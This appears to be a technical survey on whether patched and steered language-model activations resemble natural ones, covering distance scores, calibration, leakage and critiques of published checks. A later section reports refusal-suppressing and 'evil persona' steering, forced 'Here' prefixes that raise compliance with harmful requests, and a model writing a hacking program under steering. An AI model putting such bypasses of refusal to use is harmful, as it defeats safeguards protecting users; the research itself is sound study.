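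PCA can exploit this low-dimensional structure by keeping only the directions in which natural data vary most. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that it improved several image detectors. PCA is riskier for checking interventions, because a move along a discarded direction wouldn't register in the score. The evidence on which directions matter is mixed. Lee and Kang found that foreign images tended to lie along directions of low natural variance. But when Balachandran measured how a model's outputs shifted after parts of it were disabled, the 10% of directions with the highest variance held 86% to 94% of the separating signal. A researcher who knows the direction of an intervention can avoid the problem by reporting the size of the move relative to natural variation along that direction, which would be 5 standard deviations in the example above.

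### Hubs and uneven density

When all distances are nearly equal, a reference vector slightly closer to the center than the rest becomes the nearest neighbor of many others. Such points are called hubs. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for measuring and reducing this effect, also describes antihubs, which are not nearest neighbors of any other point.

Nielsen and colleagues counted a text fragment as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbors of at least 100 others, ten times the average. On Pile10k, a varied collection of texts, Pythia had 404 hubs and Llama-3-8B had 85. One fragment in Mistral-7B was a neighbor of 2,723 others. Scaling the vectors to length one cut Pythia's hubs to 156 and Llama's to 34, but left OPT's and OLMo's almost unchanged. Most hubs were unrelated to the texts they were close to; one of Pythia's was a piece of an arithmetic exercise. This makes reading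 the nearest natural example, one of the method's main attractions, less informative than it seems.

Artificial states near the center get misleadingly good scores because of the same geometry. In the 4,096-coordinate example, the average activation is 64 away from every natural activation, while natural activations are about 87 from their nearest neighbors. Researchers often use mean ablation, which replaces an activation with the average one, to see what the model loses. Without scaling, the replacement would get a better score than any natural activation, although natural activations never occur at the center. Li and colleagues make a similar point about density, which is highest at the center of a bell-shaped cloud even though nearly all the data lie in a shell around it. Scaling to length one doesn't help if natural activations share a common direction, because the average direction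 is then usually closer to each of them than they are to one another. Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones would catch these cases.

Distance scores can mislead in any number of dimensions when the reference set is denser in some regions than in others. Suppose 96% of a reference set comes from English conversations, whose activations typically lie 0.1 from their $k$-th neighbor. The other 4% comes from conversations in a rarer language, where the typical distance is 0.5. A threshold that passes 95% of natural activations might then fall at 0.2. It has the intended false-positive rate of 5%, but it flags nearly every conversation in the rarer language. It also passes an odd activation near the English ones that lies 0.18 from its $k$-th neighbor, though that activation is almost twice as isolated as they typically are.

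Local scaling, one of the hubness repairs that Nielsen and colleagues list, addresses this too. It divides the squared distance between two points by the product of their distances to their own $k$-th neighbors. For a query $q$ and its $k$-th neighbor $y$, this reduces to

$$\frac{r_k(q)}{r_k(y)}$$

The rare-language conversations now score about 1, like the English ones, and the odd state scores 1.8. But the score also tolerates larger departures in sparse regions, where there are fewer examples for comparison. Methods for reducing hubness have uneven results. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) applied one to embeddings of words that describe piano performances. The skewness of the neighbor counts, a standard measure of hubness, fell from 1.09 to 0.52 for one embedding model but only from 0.99 to 0.88 for another.

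Rescaling distance scores cannot settle how finely to divide the natural data. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a density model that tracks breeds rates every dog as a hundred times less likely than every cat. This difference is useless for finding pictures that show neither animal. Similarly, whether an unusual dialect should count against a test prompt depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Matching the reference set to that claim helps more than using a more sophisticated formula.

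For rare kinds of data, the verdict also depends on which few examples someone happened to collect. Lee and Kang studied a score based on the distance to the nearest class average, which varies from one reference set to another by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of that class in the query's direction and $n$ is its number of reference examples. In a collection of skin-lesion images, the classes had between 80 and 4,693 examples, so at equal spread the score would vary nearly eight times as much for the rarest class as for the most common one. Lee and Kang did not derive a formula for the nearest-neighbor score, but a researcher can measure its stability by resampling the reference set many times with replacement and counting how often the verdict changes. The size of the score can't replace this measurement. Nine of the eleven common scores Lee and Kang examined tended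 to be highest where the verdict was most stable.

### Cases close to the reference data

Average detection rates hide how much difficulty varies between sources of out-of-distribution text. Hofmann and colleagues reported results for each source separately, using the model trained to summarize BBC news. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for vectors computed from the input text. The last column shows results for their learned token weights.

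| Foreign texts | Nearest neighbors | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 54.3 | 97.5 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 73.8 | 98.5 |
| Reddit posts | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| Casual dialogues | 98.8 | 99.8 |

The nearest-neighbor score detects chat easily but is close to chance on news from another publisher. Learned weights do well on both, so the model's activations contained the difference and the standard procedure lost it. Learned weights don't always help much, though. For an English–French translation model, the nearest-neighbor AUROC was 94.3% on software texts but 53.3% on the news sentences of a standard 2014 test set, and learned weights raised the news figure only to 56.4%.

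Other text results are similar. Balachandran trained a classifier on newsgroup messages, excluding those about Mac hardware, and then tried to detect the excluded messages. Nearest neighbors had an AUROC of 0.571 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.514, compared with 0.882 for a supervised linear classifier. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested distance scores on text embeddings as safety filters for language models. Nearest neighbors had reasonable AUROCs on toxicity benchmarks, but at the threshold that classified 95% of one class correctly, every method misclassified more than 80% of the other. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing on most benchmarks. The drop is smaller with images. In *MahaVar*'s tests with CIFAR-100 as the natural data, the normalized Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 86.9% on pictures of house numbers and 77.0% on the much more similar CIFAR-10.

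Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that detection becomes harder when nothing guarantees a gap between natural and foreign data, and that the two may overlap. A small intervention on a natural activation keeps it close to natural data. Moving an activation can't change its distance to the $k$-th neighbor by more than the length of the move. If a natural activation scores 0.2 below the threshold, no move shorter than 0.2 can get it flagged, even if the move completely changes the model's answer.

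A detector can also perform poorly because the reference set contains the kind of input it is supposed to flag. Balachandran tested detectors on scanned documents, treating memos as out-of-distribution even though the reference set contained memos. The nearest-neighbor detector had an AUROC of 0.634, and a more elaborate detector had 0.326, well below chance. After he removed memos from both the training data and the reference set, the AUROCs rose to 0.924 and 0.911. A reference set of chatbot conversations could have the same problem if some of them came from earlier red-teaming, because new red-team prompts would then look ordinary.

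Balachandran also retracted an earlier claim that the gap between supervised and distance-based detection widens as foreign data get closer to natural data. The original correlation was −0.79, but he had measured closeness with a detection score. When he measured closeness independently, the correlation was −0.035.

### Scores that someone has optimized

A similar circularity arises when researchers use the same score to choose an artificial state and to check that it is realistic. A low score is evidence of realism only if unrealistic states seldom get one. Suppose half of all candidate prompts are realistic, and 95% of realistic prompts score low enough to pass a check, as do 20% of unrealistic ones. A prompt that passes then has an 83% chance of being realistic. If a researcher instead writes ten versions of every prompt and keeps the one with the lowest score, nearly all realistic prompts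 pass, but so do 89% of unrealistic ones, assuming the versions pass or fail independently. The chance that a passing prompt is realistic falls to 53%, barely above the 50% for all candidates.

Gradient descent has the same effect on a much larger scale. A researcher could add a distance penalty to the objective of distributed alignment search. The resulting activations would be closer to natural ones, and the score would measure that distance correctly. But a low score would no longer be strong evidence that the model processes the activation in its usual way, because the optimization favors any activation that combines a low score with the desired answer, regardless of the computation that produces that answer. Adjusting the steering strength, the layer or $k$ until the result passes is less deliberate and has a milder version of this effect.

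When a state has been selected for its low distance score, the remedy is to judge it with evidence that wasn't used to select it, and to report how many candidates were tried. A fresh reference set guards against a state that merely happens to lie close to a few of the original examples. A different distance computed from the same activations adds less, because it may well miss the same differences. A different kind of evidence, such as a test of which computation produced the answer, is more independent.

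## Calibrating the score against natural data

We can't tell whether a distance of 0.48 is large or small until we know what natural activations score under the same conditions. Calibration means scoring natural examples that are not in the reference set, then choosing a threshold that flags a known share of them. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the natural examples and keeping them separate from the experiment.

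### Choosing the natural population

For a language model, "natural" data could refer to its pretraining text, its users' conversations or the prompts of a single task, and the score depends on which one is used as the reference set. Suppose a researcher patches activations while a chatbot solves arithmetic problems, and one patched activation resembles those the model computes when it writes poetry. That activation has no close neighbors in a reference set of arithmetic prompts but many in a sample of deployment traffic, which includes requests for poems.

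Both verdicts are correct, so the choice of reference data depends on the claim. Someone explaining how the model does arithmetic needs arithmetic prompts, and someone estimating how often users will see a behavior needs deployment traffic. Pretraining text suits claims about a base model, which has not been further trained as an assistant, but it suits claims about a chatbot less well because ordinary web pages lack the markers that surround each message in a chat. Outside researchers rarely have access to the pretraining data or the traffic, and if they use a public substitute, the verdict applies to the substitute rather than the original data.

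*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference population matters. The method steers a model toward truthful answers, but weakens the steering on prompts unlike those of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, its out-of-distribution score separated TruthfulQA prompts from the exam questions of MMLU with an AUROC of 100%, and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, with an AUROC of 83.8%. Real searches are surely closer to everyday use than benchmark questions are, but they counted as out of distribution because "natural" here meant "from TruthfulQA". That definition is sensible for deciding where a truthfulness edit applies, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a prompt is realistic.

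Some scores compare an activation with two populations. LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures for language models, includes a relative Mahalanobis distance, which is an activation's distance to the task data minus its distance to general-purpose text. An activation at distance 40 from the task data and 70 from general text scores −30. So does one at distances 400 and 430, although it is far from both. The relative distance helps tell which of the two populations an ordinary text belongs to, but an intervention can produce states that belong to neither.

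### Matching the conditions

Even within the right population, reference activations from the wrong layer or token position give misleading percentiles. A second experiment by Dalili and colleagues shows this for token positions. They built a simpler gate from nearest-neighbor distances, which other steering methods can also use. It multiplies the steering by

$$g(x) = \left[1 + \left(\frac{r_k(x)}{r_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{200}\right]^{-1}$$

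where $r_k(x)$ is the distance from the prompt's last activation to its 32nd-closest neighbor, measured along the surface of the sphere, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is a cutoff taken from the reference set. The large exponent makes the gate almost a switch. A prompt 1% closer than the cutoff keeps 88% of the steering, and one 1% farther keeps 12%.

The reference activations came from TruthfulQA questions followed by answers, but the gate scored prompts that had no answer yet. As a result, the median TruthfulQA prompt fell at the 96th percentile of the reference distances, so a rule that flagged everything above the 95th percentile would have flagged more than half of these prompts instead of 5%. The median prompt from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell at the 99.2nd percentile.

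Dalili and colleagues put the cutoff at the 98th percentile, between the two medians, and Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 47.5%, close to the 48.7% it reached without steering. At the 99.5th percentile, the gate allowed steering on most math problems and accuracy fell to 11.6%. On Mistral-7B, math accuracy stayed near 36% at every cutoff they tried, but the 98th-percentile cutoff blocked most of the improvement in truthfulness. The same percentile therefore affected the two models quite differently.

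Their main method compares prompts with prompts, and its effect on math accuracy changed more gradually as they varied the cutoff. Better matching probably explains part of this. The main method also uses a different score and reduces the steering linearly instead of switching it off, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching.

Prompt format can also affect the score. Dalili and colleagues note that their MMLU and GSM8K prompts contained worked examples, while Natural Questions reused the TruthfulQA instruction, so part of the near-perfect separation reflects formatting. A researcher who compares test scenarios in one chat format with user conversations in another could get the same separation even if the contents were identical. Context length can have a similar effect, because an activation after 3,000 tokens draws on far more text than one after 30.

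The last condition to match is the class the edited activation should represent. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) measures distance to prompts on which the model already shows the target behavior. If it had pooled these with the other prompts, an edit that left the activation unchanged would have passed easily.

Each added matching condition shrinks the sample. Ten thousand natural activations from one layer, divided evenly among four length bands and five classes, leave 500 for each combination. If half of those form the reference set, 250 remain to set the threshold. It makes sense to match first on the conditions that change natural scores most, which researchers can find by comparing scores across subgroups of the natural data.

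### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the reference set contains the activation under test, or something derived from the same source. The score is then low for a trivial reason. In the earlier example of activations with 4,096 independent coordinates, the closest of 100,000 reference vectors is about 87 away. An edit of length 30 in a random direction raises that distance to about 92, well above what natural activations score. But if the reference set contains the unedited activation, the closest neighbor is only 30 away, and the edited activation looks more natural than any real one. Patching has the same problem if the reference set contains the activation the patch came from.

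Using a larger $k$ protects against one leaked vector, but not against many near-copies. Prompts for patching experiments often come from a template, and twenty prompts that differ only in a city's name can fill all the neighbor slots. Neighboring tokens from one conversation can do the same. The safest rule is to remove every reference example that shares a template, document or conversation with the query. The same rule has to apply when scoring the calibration examples. Otherwise their near-copies stay in the reference set and their scores come out too low.

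When Dalili and colleagues measured distances within their reference data, they excluded only the example itself from its neighbors. They had 5,918 question-answer pairs from 817 questions, or about seven per question, so the neighbors could include other answers to the same question. The effect is probably small with $k=32$, because these answers can't make up all 32 neighbors, but with $k=1$ one of them would often determine the score.

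Details shared between the trusted data and the test data can also inflate results. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, from a nonprofit research group, describes experiments in which names triggered anomalous behavior and detectors were used to detect it from the model's activations. When the group made sure that names in the trusted data did not reappear in the test data, detection became harder on some datasets, presumably because the overlap had made the earlier results look better than they were.

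### From a distance to a p-value

With a reference set and a separate group of $n$ natural examples, a researcher can turn a distance into a conformal p-value. Let $s$ be the query's score and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the scores of the held-out examples, all measured to the same reference set. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the held-out examples that score at least as high as the query. If 4 of 999 do, $p$ is 5/1000, or 0.005.

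The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the query and the held-out examples is equally likely. A natural query from the same population as the held-out examples satisfies this, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, and $p$ is at most 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. The guarantee doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution or even a good score. It fails if the held-out examples come from different layers, positions or prompt formats than the query, which is why matching comes before the formula.

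With $n$ held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so with 99 examples no state can get a p-value below 0.01, however unusual it is. A small sample also makes the threshold uncertain. A 5% threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate only on average over the calibration samples a researcher might have drawn. For a particular sample of 99, the true rate usually lies between about 2% and 10%. With 999, it usually lies between about 4% and 6%.

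Held-out examples must be kept separate from the examples used for calibration. Dalili and colleagues report that their main gate kept 85.1% of the steering strength on TruthfulQA prompts, averaged over prompts, for both Llama and Mistral. The gate keeps full strength up to the 70th percentile and then falls linearly to zero. Any 817 distinct scores ranked among themselves would give 85.1%, whatever the model, so the figure doesn't show how the gate would treat new prompts. For their truthfulness tests, they did calibrate the gate on one half of the questions and apply it to the other half.

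Using separate activations to fit the score and to set its threshold matters even more for Mahalanobis distances than for nearest-neighbor distances, because the mean and covariance adapt to the activations used to fit them. For example, if they are fitted to 200 normally distributed activations with 50 coordinates each, more than half of new natural activations exceed the 95th percentile of the fitted activations' distances.

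A p-value of 0.005 means that about 1 in 200 natural states score at least this high, not that the state has a 0.5% chance of being natural. A large p-value means only that the score did not detect anything unusual. Mean ablation can also produce unusually low scores, which the formula above does not flag. To catch both extremes, the researcher can compute a second p-value by counting held-out scores at or below $s$, then double the smaller of the two.

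### Many states, related tokens and changing data

An experiment that patches 30 layers on each of 50 prompts produces 1,500 states. Even if all of them were natural, a 5% threshold would flag about 75. So 80 flags would not suggest a problem, but 300 would mean that many of the states are unusual.

Standard corrections for multiple tests make it harder to flag a state, so here they can let unrealistic states pass. Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,500, or 1 in 30,000. A p-value that small requires at least 29,999 held-out examples, so with a smaller sample every state passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all flags, is less strict. But with 999 held-out examples the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so at a 5% limit the procedure flags either at least 30 of the 1,500 states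 or none.

In most research, corrections for multiple comparisons make it harder for scientists to find the effect they hope for. But someone checking an intervention usually hopes to find nothing unusual, so a stricter threshold makes it easier to get the result they want. Corrections are appropriate for deciding which individual states to discard. For judging the experiment as a whole, it is more informative to compare the uncorrected share of flagged states with the 5% expected by chance.

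Checking the full distribution of p-values is better still, because it can catch problems that individual scores miss. Natural states should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method of Vogels and colleagues applies the strongest steering that keeps an activation within the 95th percentile of natural distances, so wherever such a strength exists, the steered activation ends up exactly on that boundary. Each one passes individually, but natural activations would never all lie at the same distance from the center.

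The tokens of one conversation share a topic, a writer and a format, so their scores rise and fall together. If $n$ calibration activations come in groups of $m$, and scores within a group have correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information about the average score as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent activations. For 1,000 activations taken from ten conversations, with a correlation of 0.3, that is about 33. If the conversation determined the score completely, there would be only ten independent values, and the smallest defensible p-value would be 1/11, or 0.09. Sampling one token per conversation avoids the problem. A researcher who needs all the tokens can reduce each conversation to one number, such as its highest score, and do the same for the queries.

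Correlation among the tested states also makes the number of flags more variable. The expected number for 1,500 natural states is still 75, but if they come from only 15 conversations, the actual number could easily be 0 or 300.

Natural data also change over time. Users find new applications, and products add new instructions to every prompt. A new version of the model produces different activations for the same text, so it requires a new reference set. Gradual changes in traffic are harder to notice, but scoring a fresh natural sample alongside each experiment will reveal the larger ones. A 5% threshold should flag about ten of 200 fresh conversations. If it flags 24, the threshold is out of date, and flags on the artificial states are hard to interpret until the researcher recalibrates.

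### Five published checks

Besides the two steering methods and the study of verbal confidence, two other papers use rules of this kind. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild et al., 2026) steered a model that recognizes individual gorillas and checked whether the results still looked like ordinary image vectors. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a general-purpose software library for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

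| Source | What it scores | Limit | Nominal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolting and colleagues | Final vector of a steered image | 99th percentile of nearest-neighbor distances | 1% |
| Vogels and colleagues | Steered activation, after PCA | 95th percentile of Mahalanobis distances | 5% |
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Size of the change caused by an intervention | Differences between natural trials | None given |
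| Dalili and colleagues, neighbor gate | Prompt before steering | 98th percentile of distances to the 32nd neighbor | 2% |
| Nadaf | Patched activation | Mahalanobis distance of 2 | None given |

Nolting and colleagues come closest to the standard nearest-neighbor procedure. They measure the distance from each image in a stored gallery to its nearest neighbor and set the limit at the 99th percentile of these distances. A steered image counts as degraded if its distance to the nearest gallery image exceeds that limit. They apply the check to the model's final 256-dimensional vector rather than the layer they edited, so it can detect disturbances that develop in later layers.

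When they test which gorilla a steered image resembles, they exclude gallery images of the same animal, because these cluster too tightly for steering to have any effect. They don't mention this exclusion when they describe the limit, so the typical closest neighbor there is probably another picture of the same gorilla. If the check compared steered images only with other gorillas, it would flag many ordinary pictures too. Running it on unsteered images would measure its false-alarm rate.

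Vogels and colleagues liken their 95th percentile to a 5% significance level. The comparison holds only for new activations of the same kind, and they don't describe a held-out sample in their account of the method. They fit their distributions to the last token of each prompt because activations at answer tokens may be distributed differently from those at prompt tokens. But the method sets a steering strength at every token position, including those in the answer. If no strength brings an activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest, so some activations can remain out of distribution.

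*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* compares the size of an intervention's change with the differences between pairs of natural trials, and finds that the changes stay within that range. This test is lenient because a change can pass it and still move an activation far outside the natural data. In the 4,096-coordinate example, two natural activations are typically 90.5 apart, so a change of length 60 passes. But if that change points in a random direction, the edited activation ends up about 109 from a typical natural one, and natural distances vary by only about 1. The paper's comparison with edits at a neighboring control position is stronger evidence.

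The neighbor gate of Dalili and colleagues differs in that it scores the prompt before any steering. It can prevent steering where the method has no relevant data. On Llama, it raised their own method's GSM8K accuracy from 1.3% to 47.7% and lowered truthfulness by 4.5 points. But a prompt that passes the gate can still produce an unnatural activation once steering begins.

### Testing a Mahalanobis threshold of 2

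Nadaf's library is meant to address Grant and colleagues' concern about unrealistic interventions. For each model component, it computes the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from natural activations. By default, it flags distances above 2, which the paper describes as standard deviations ($\sigma$).

For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution, a threshold of 2 flags 4.6% of natural values. The same threshold flags 13.5% of natural points with two coordinates and 94.7% with ten, because the squared distance adds up the squared deviations in all coordinates. With $d$ coordinates, the squared distance of a natural point averages $d$, so a typical distance is about $\sqrt{d}$. For 768 coordinates that is 27.7, with a spread of about 0.7. The two reward models in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096 coordinates, so a typical distance is 64 and a natural activation would essentially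 never score below 2.

The threshold could still make sense if the library rescales the distance before applying it. Nadaf's formula includes no rescaling, and the *reward-lens* package page doesn't mention any in its description of the module, so it is unclear whether the library does this. Without rescaling, it would flag nearly every natural activation. If it divided the distance by $\sqrt{d}$, natural activations would score very close to 1, and it would flag almost none of them. If it subtracted the average natural distance and divided by the spread, a threshold of 2 would flag about 2% of them. This last option best fits the phrase "units of $\sigma$".

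Nadaf's experiments used about 695 pairs of answers, or 1,390 answers per model, which is too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix over 4,096 coordinates. The pseudo-inverse, a common workaround, gives every activation used in the fit the same distance, about 37 in this case, so a user would learn nothing from checking the threshold on those activations.

If the distance is not rescaled, the library's other outputs also stop reflecting how natural the patches are. The library labels a flagged patch pernicious when its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward between the two answers, and harmless when the effect is smaller. With every patch flagged, the label depends only on the size of the effect. The library also computes a reliability score, one minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and warns the user when the score falls below 0.7. In a model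 with 32 layers and two components per layer, the warning would appear whenever patches to 20 or more of the 64 components reached the 10% threshold, however natural the patches were.

Users can tell which case applies by running the check on a few hundred unpatched activations that they didn't use to fit it. Another Mahalanobis detector, documented by the machine-learning software company Seldon, has no default threshold. This is less convenient but safer, since no single threshold suits every model and layer.

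### Measuring missed cases

Calibrating on natural data can set the false-alarm rate, but it can't measure how many unnatural states a score misses. For example, a score that ignores the activation and returns a random number is perfectly calibrated. Its p-values are evenly spread, and a 5% threshold flags 5% of natural states, but it misses 95% of unnatural ones.

How much we learn from a pass therefore depends on the detection rate. For example, two checks could both have a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that they flag 5% of natural states. If the first flags 90% of unnatural states, natural states pass it 9.5 times as often as unnatural ones, and a pass is good evidence that a state is natural. If the second flags 10% of unnatural states, natural states pass it 1.06 times as often, and a pass is almost no evidence.

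Measuring the detection rate requires known positives, states a researcher has good reason to call unnatural. Some are easy to make, such as activations scaled up tenfold, moved in random directions, or steered so strongly that the model's output becomes incoherent. EleutherAI's experiments had known positives because the names in the prompts marked the anomalous cases. Planting a hidden pathway in a model provides positives that are a harder test.

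Known positives should resemble the errors that the check is supposed to catch, in both type and size. Dalili and colleagues report an average AUROC of 93% on Llama, using prompts from other tasks as positives. That is the right test for a gate on prompts, but it doesn't measure how well the same score would detect a steered activation. A check that catches every edit exaggerated tenfold might miss all edits of ordinary strength, so detection rates should come from edits about as large as the ones in the experiment. The number of positives also limits the conclusion. If a check catches all of 60 positives, its true miss rate could still be nearly 5%.

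### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the check and to judge what a pass is worth:

- the claim, the natural population it concerns, and the source and date of the natural sample;
- the layer, token positions, prompt format and range of context lengths, for both natural and artificial states;
- the distance formula, any rescaling, and the value of $k$;
- the sizes of the reference and calibration sets, counted in independent documents or conversations as well as in tokens;
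- the rule for removing the unedited activation, the patch's source and their near-copies;
- the full distribution of scores for natural, unedited and edited states, together with the share of each that the threshold flags;
- the detection rate on known positives, listed by size of edit;
- the number of layers, strengths and thresholds the researchers tried before settling on the reported ones.

A paper could report most of this in a sentence or two, for instance that a threshold set on 999 held-out conversations at a 5% false-alarm rate flagged 6% of 400 steered activations, 88% of random edits twice as long as the steering, and 12% of random edits of the same length. The 12% shows that the check could hardly detect edits of that size, so the 6% is less reassuring than it would look by itself.

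## How far patching and steering move activations from natural ones

Patching can produce an unnatural activation even when both runs it draws on are ordinary. If a researcher replaces a whole activation, the new one is at least a vector that the model computed in one of the runs. But many patches swap only some coordinates, and the result can combine values that never occur together on natural inputs.

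### Mixing coordinates from two activations

Grant and colleagues illustrate the problem with natural activations that fill a disc of radius $r$ centered at the origin. Suppose the source activation is $(r, 0)$ and the target activation is $(0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from source to target gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, about 41% farther than the farthest natural activations.

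This is the worst case for a disc. If the researcher instead picks both activations uniformly at random from the disc, about 9.5% of the patched activations land outside it. Correlated coordinates can make the problem much worse. If two standard normal coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, a patch that takes them from unrelated runs destroys the correlation, and a Mahalanobis threshold that flags 5% of natural activations flags about 46% of patched ones. If the coordinates were independent, patching would not change the flag rate.

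Grant and colleagues prove more generally that patching never leaves the natural region only if the region contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take individually. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural activation with the right first value, patching in the second value from another natural activation, then the third, and so on. If no patch ever leaves the region, the finished combination must be in it too. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes have this property.

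Distributed alignment search swaps learned coordinates, so for this method the box would have to line up with the learned directions. Real activations are unlikely to fill such a box, because their coordinates are correlated. But the theorem proves only that some pairs of natural activations produce an unnatural patch. We need measurements to find out how often this happens and how far the patched activations land from natural ones.

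### Measurements on language models

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those produced by three kinds of intervention. For mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two average activations, they repeated an earlier experiment on how Llama-3-8B-Instruct keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer. For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 reconstructed activations from layer 25 of the same model with 2,000 natural ones. For DAS, they compared 1,000 patched activations from a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model with 1,000 natural ones.

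Their main metric was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the vectors in one collection would have to move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between natural activations and the natural activations that the intervention was supposed to imitate. All three interventions exceeded this baseline. They also measured the distance from each activation to its nearest natural neighbor, using both straight-line and cosine distance, and averaged the results over each collection.

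Averages show that interventions shift the population, but not how many individual activations would fail a check. If a tenth of the activations move by 10 units and the rest don't move, the average move is 1 unit, the same as if every activation moved by 1. A threshold of 5 units would flag a tenth of the activations in the first case and none in the second. Grant and colleagues plotted mean-difference patching at layer 10, where the earth mover's distance was smallest, but noted that this distance did not always match how different the natural and patched activations looked. They conclude that departures from the natural distribution are common, not that the three methods are invalid.

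Steering can move activations very far. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation it is added to. If the two have equal length and are at right angles, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original activation. After both are scaled to length one, the sum and the original activation are 0.77 apart.

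Strong steering also makes the output worse. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The models' preference for the target concept rose at first and then leveled off, while their ability to produce coherent, relevant text was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. They attribute the decline to activations leaving the region where natural ones concentrate. Their evidence is that curves derived from this assumption fit the results, which is weaker evidence than a measured distance.

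### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

Mishra and colleagues prove that no prompt produces the steered activations. Their proof has to account for the fact that steering vectors usually come from the model's own activations rather than being random, so a prompt could conceivably produce the same activations by coincidence.

To exclude it, Mishra and colleagues treat the model's parameters $\Theta$ as the random quantity. For two fixed prompts, let $a(\Theta)$ be the natural activation from one, $b(\Theta)$ the activation from the other just before the steering vector is added, and $v(\Theta)$ the steering vector. They define

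$$g(\Theta) = \lVert a(\Theta) - b(\Theta) - v(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

which is zero only if the steered activation matches the natural one. In a transformer with smooth activation functions such as GELU, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of parameters for which the activations differ is therefore enough to show that a match has probability zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one. Earlier work had shown that training for a finite number of steps preserves this kind of result.

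The proof treats activations as exact real numbers. Computers round them, so two activations could in principle end up identical, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The paper's experiments gave the same outcome on a model with four-bit parameters.

The theorem holds for edits of any size, so a check for exact reachability would reject steering both at full strength and at a millionth of it. A useful check has to measure how far activations are from natural ones, and the paper's experiments offer some evidence about that distance for steered activations.

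SipIt, the algorithm that failed to recover prompts from steered activations, runs every token in the vocabulary through the model at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and repeats this at the next position. Mishra and colleagues tested it on ten prompts steered with a vector that suppresses refusals and ten steered with one that induces an "evil" persona. It failed because even the closest token's activation at the first position was a poor match.

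When Mishra and colleagues kept the closest token anyway and continued the search, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. Without steering, the model responded to this prompt normally. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused to write a hacking program that it had started to write under steering. Interpreting a steered activation by its nearest natural example can therefore be misleading, since here the closest match came from a prompt that led to the opposite behavior. The search built prompts token by token and considered only those of the same length, so it may have missed a closer match.

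In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues looked for longer prompts that would have the same effect as the refusal vector. They put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. The prompts and the steering produced similar behavior through different internal states. Some of the added distance may come from the longer context alone, and a run with harmless examples would show how much.

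The fact that a state is unreachable is also weak evidence about whether a prompt can produce the same behavior. On 572 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied 3.8% of the time. When Mishra and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "Here", it complied 92.8% of the time, and steering raised the rate to 99.0%. A version of the model trained to resist internal perturbations never complied, even when its answers were forced to begin with "Here", but it complied 91.0% of the time under steering. Steering success therefore predicted the effect of a simple attack in the first model but not in the second.

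### How models process natural and synthetic activations

A distance describes where an activation lies, but not whether later layers process it as they would a natural one. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, using artificial activations of increasing realism. The least realistic had natural lengths but random directions. They made "shuffled" activations by taking each coordinate from a different natural activation, which amounts to an extreme form of coordinate patching. They sampled the most realistic activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural ones.

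The researchers then measured how much the model's layers changed each activation's length. Natural activations usually became moderately longer, while shuffled and Gaussian ones became shorter at many layers. The shortening is surprising because a layer adds its output to the activation, and in a space with thousands of dimensions an unrelated vector would almost never point backward along it. A threshold on this change separated natural from Gaussian activations with AUROCs of 0.965 on Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 on Llama and 0.997 on OLMo 3 7B. These figures come from each model's best layer, so a check at a layer chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

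This result shows a weakness of the Mahalanobis distance. The Gaussian activations have the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so their squared Mahalanobis distances have the same average. A check based on that distance would be unlikely to flag them, even though the model's layers respond to them quite differently than to natural ones.

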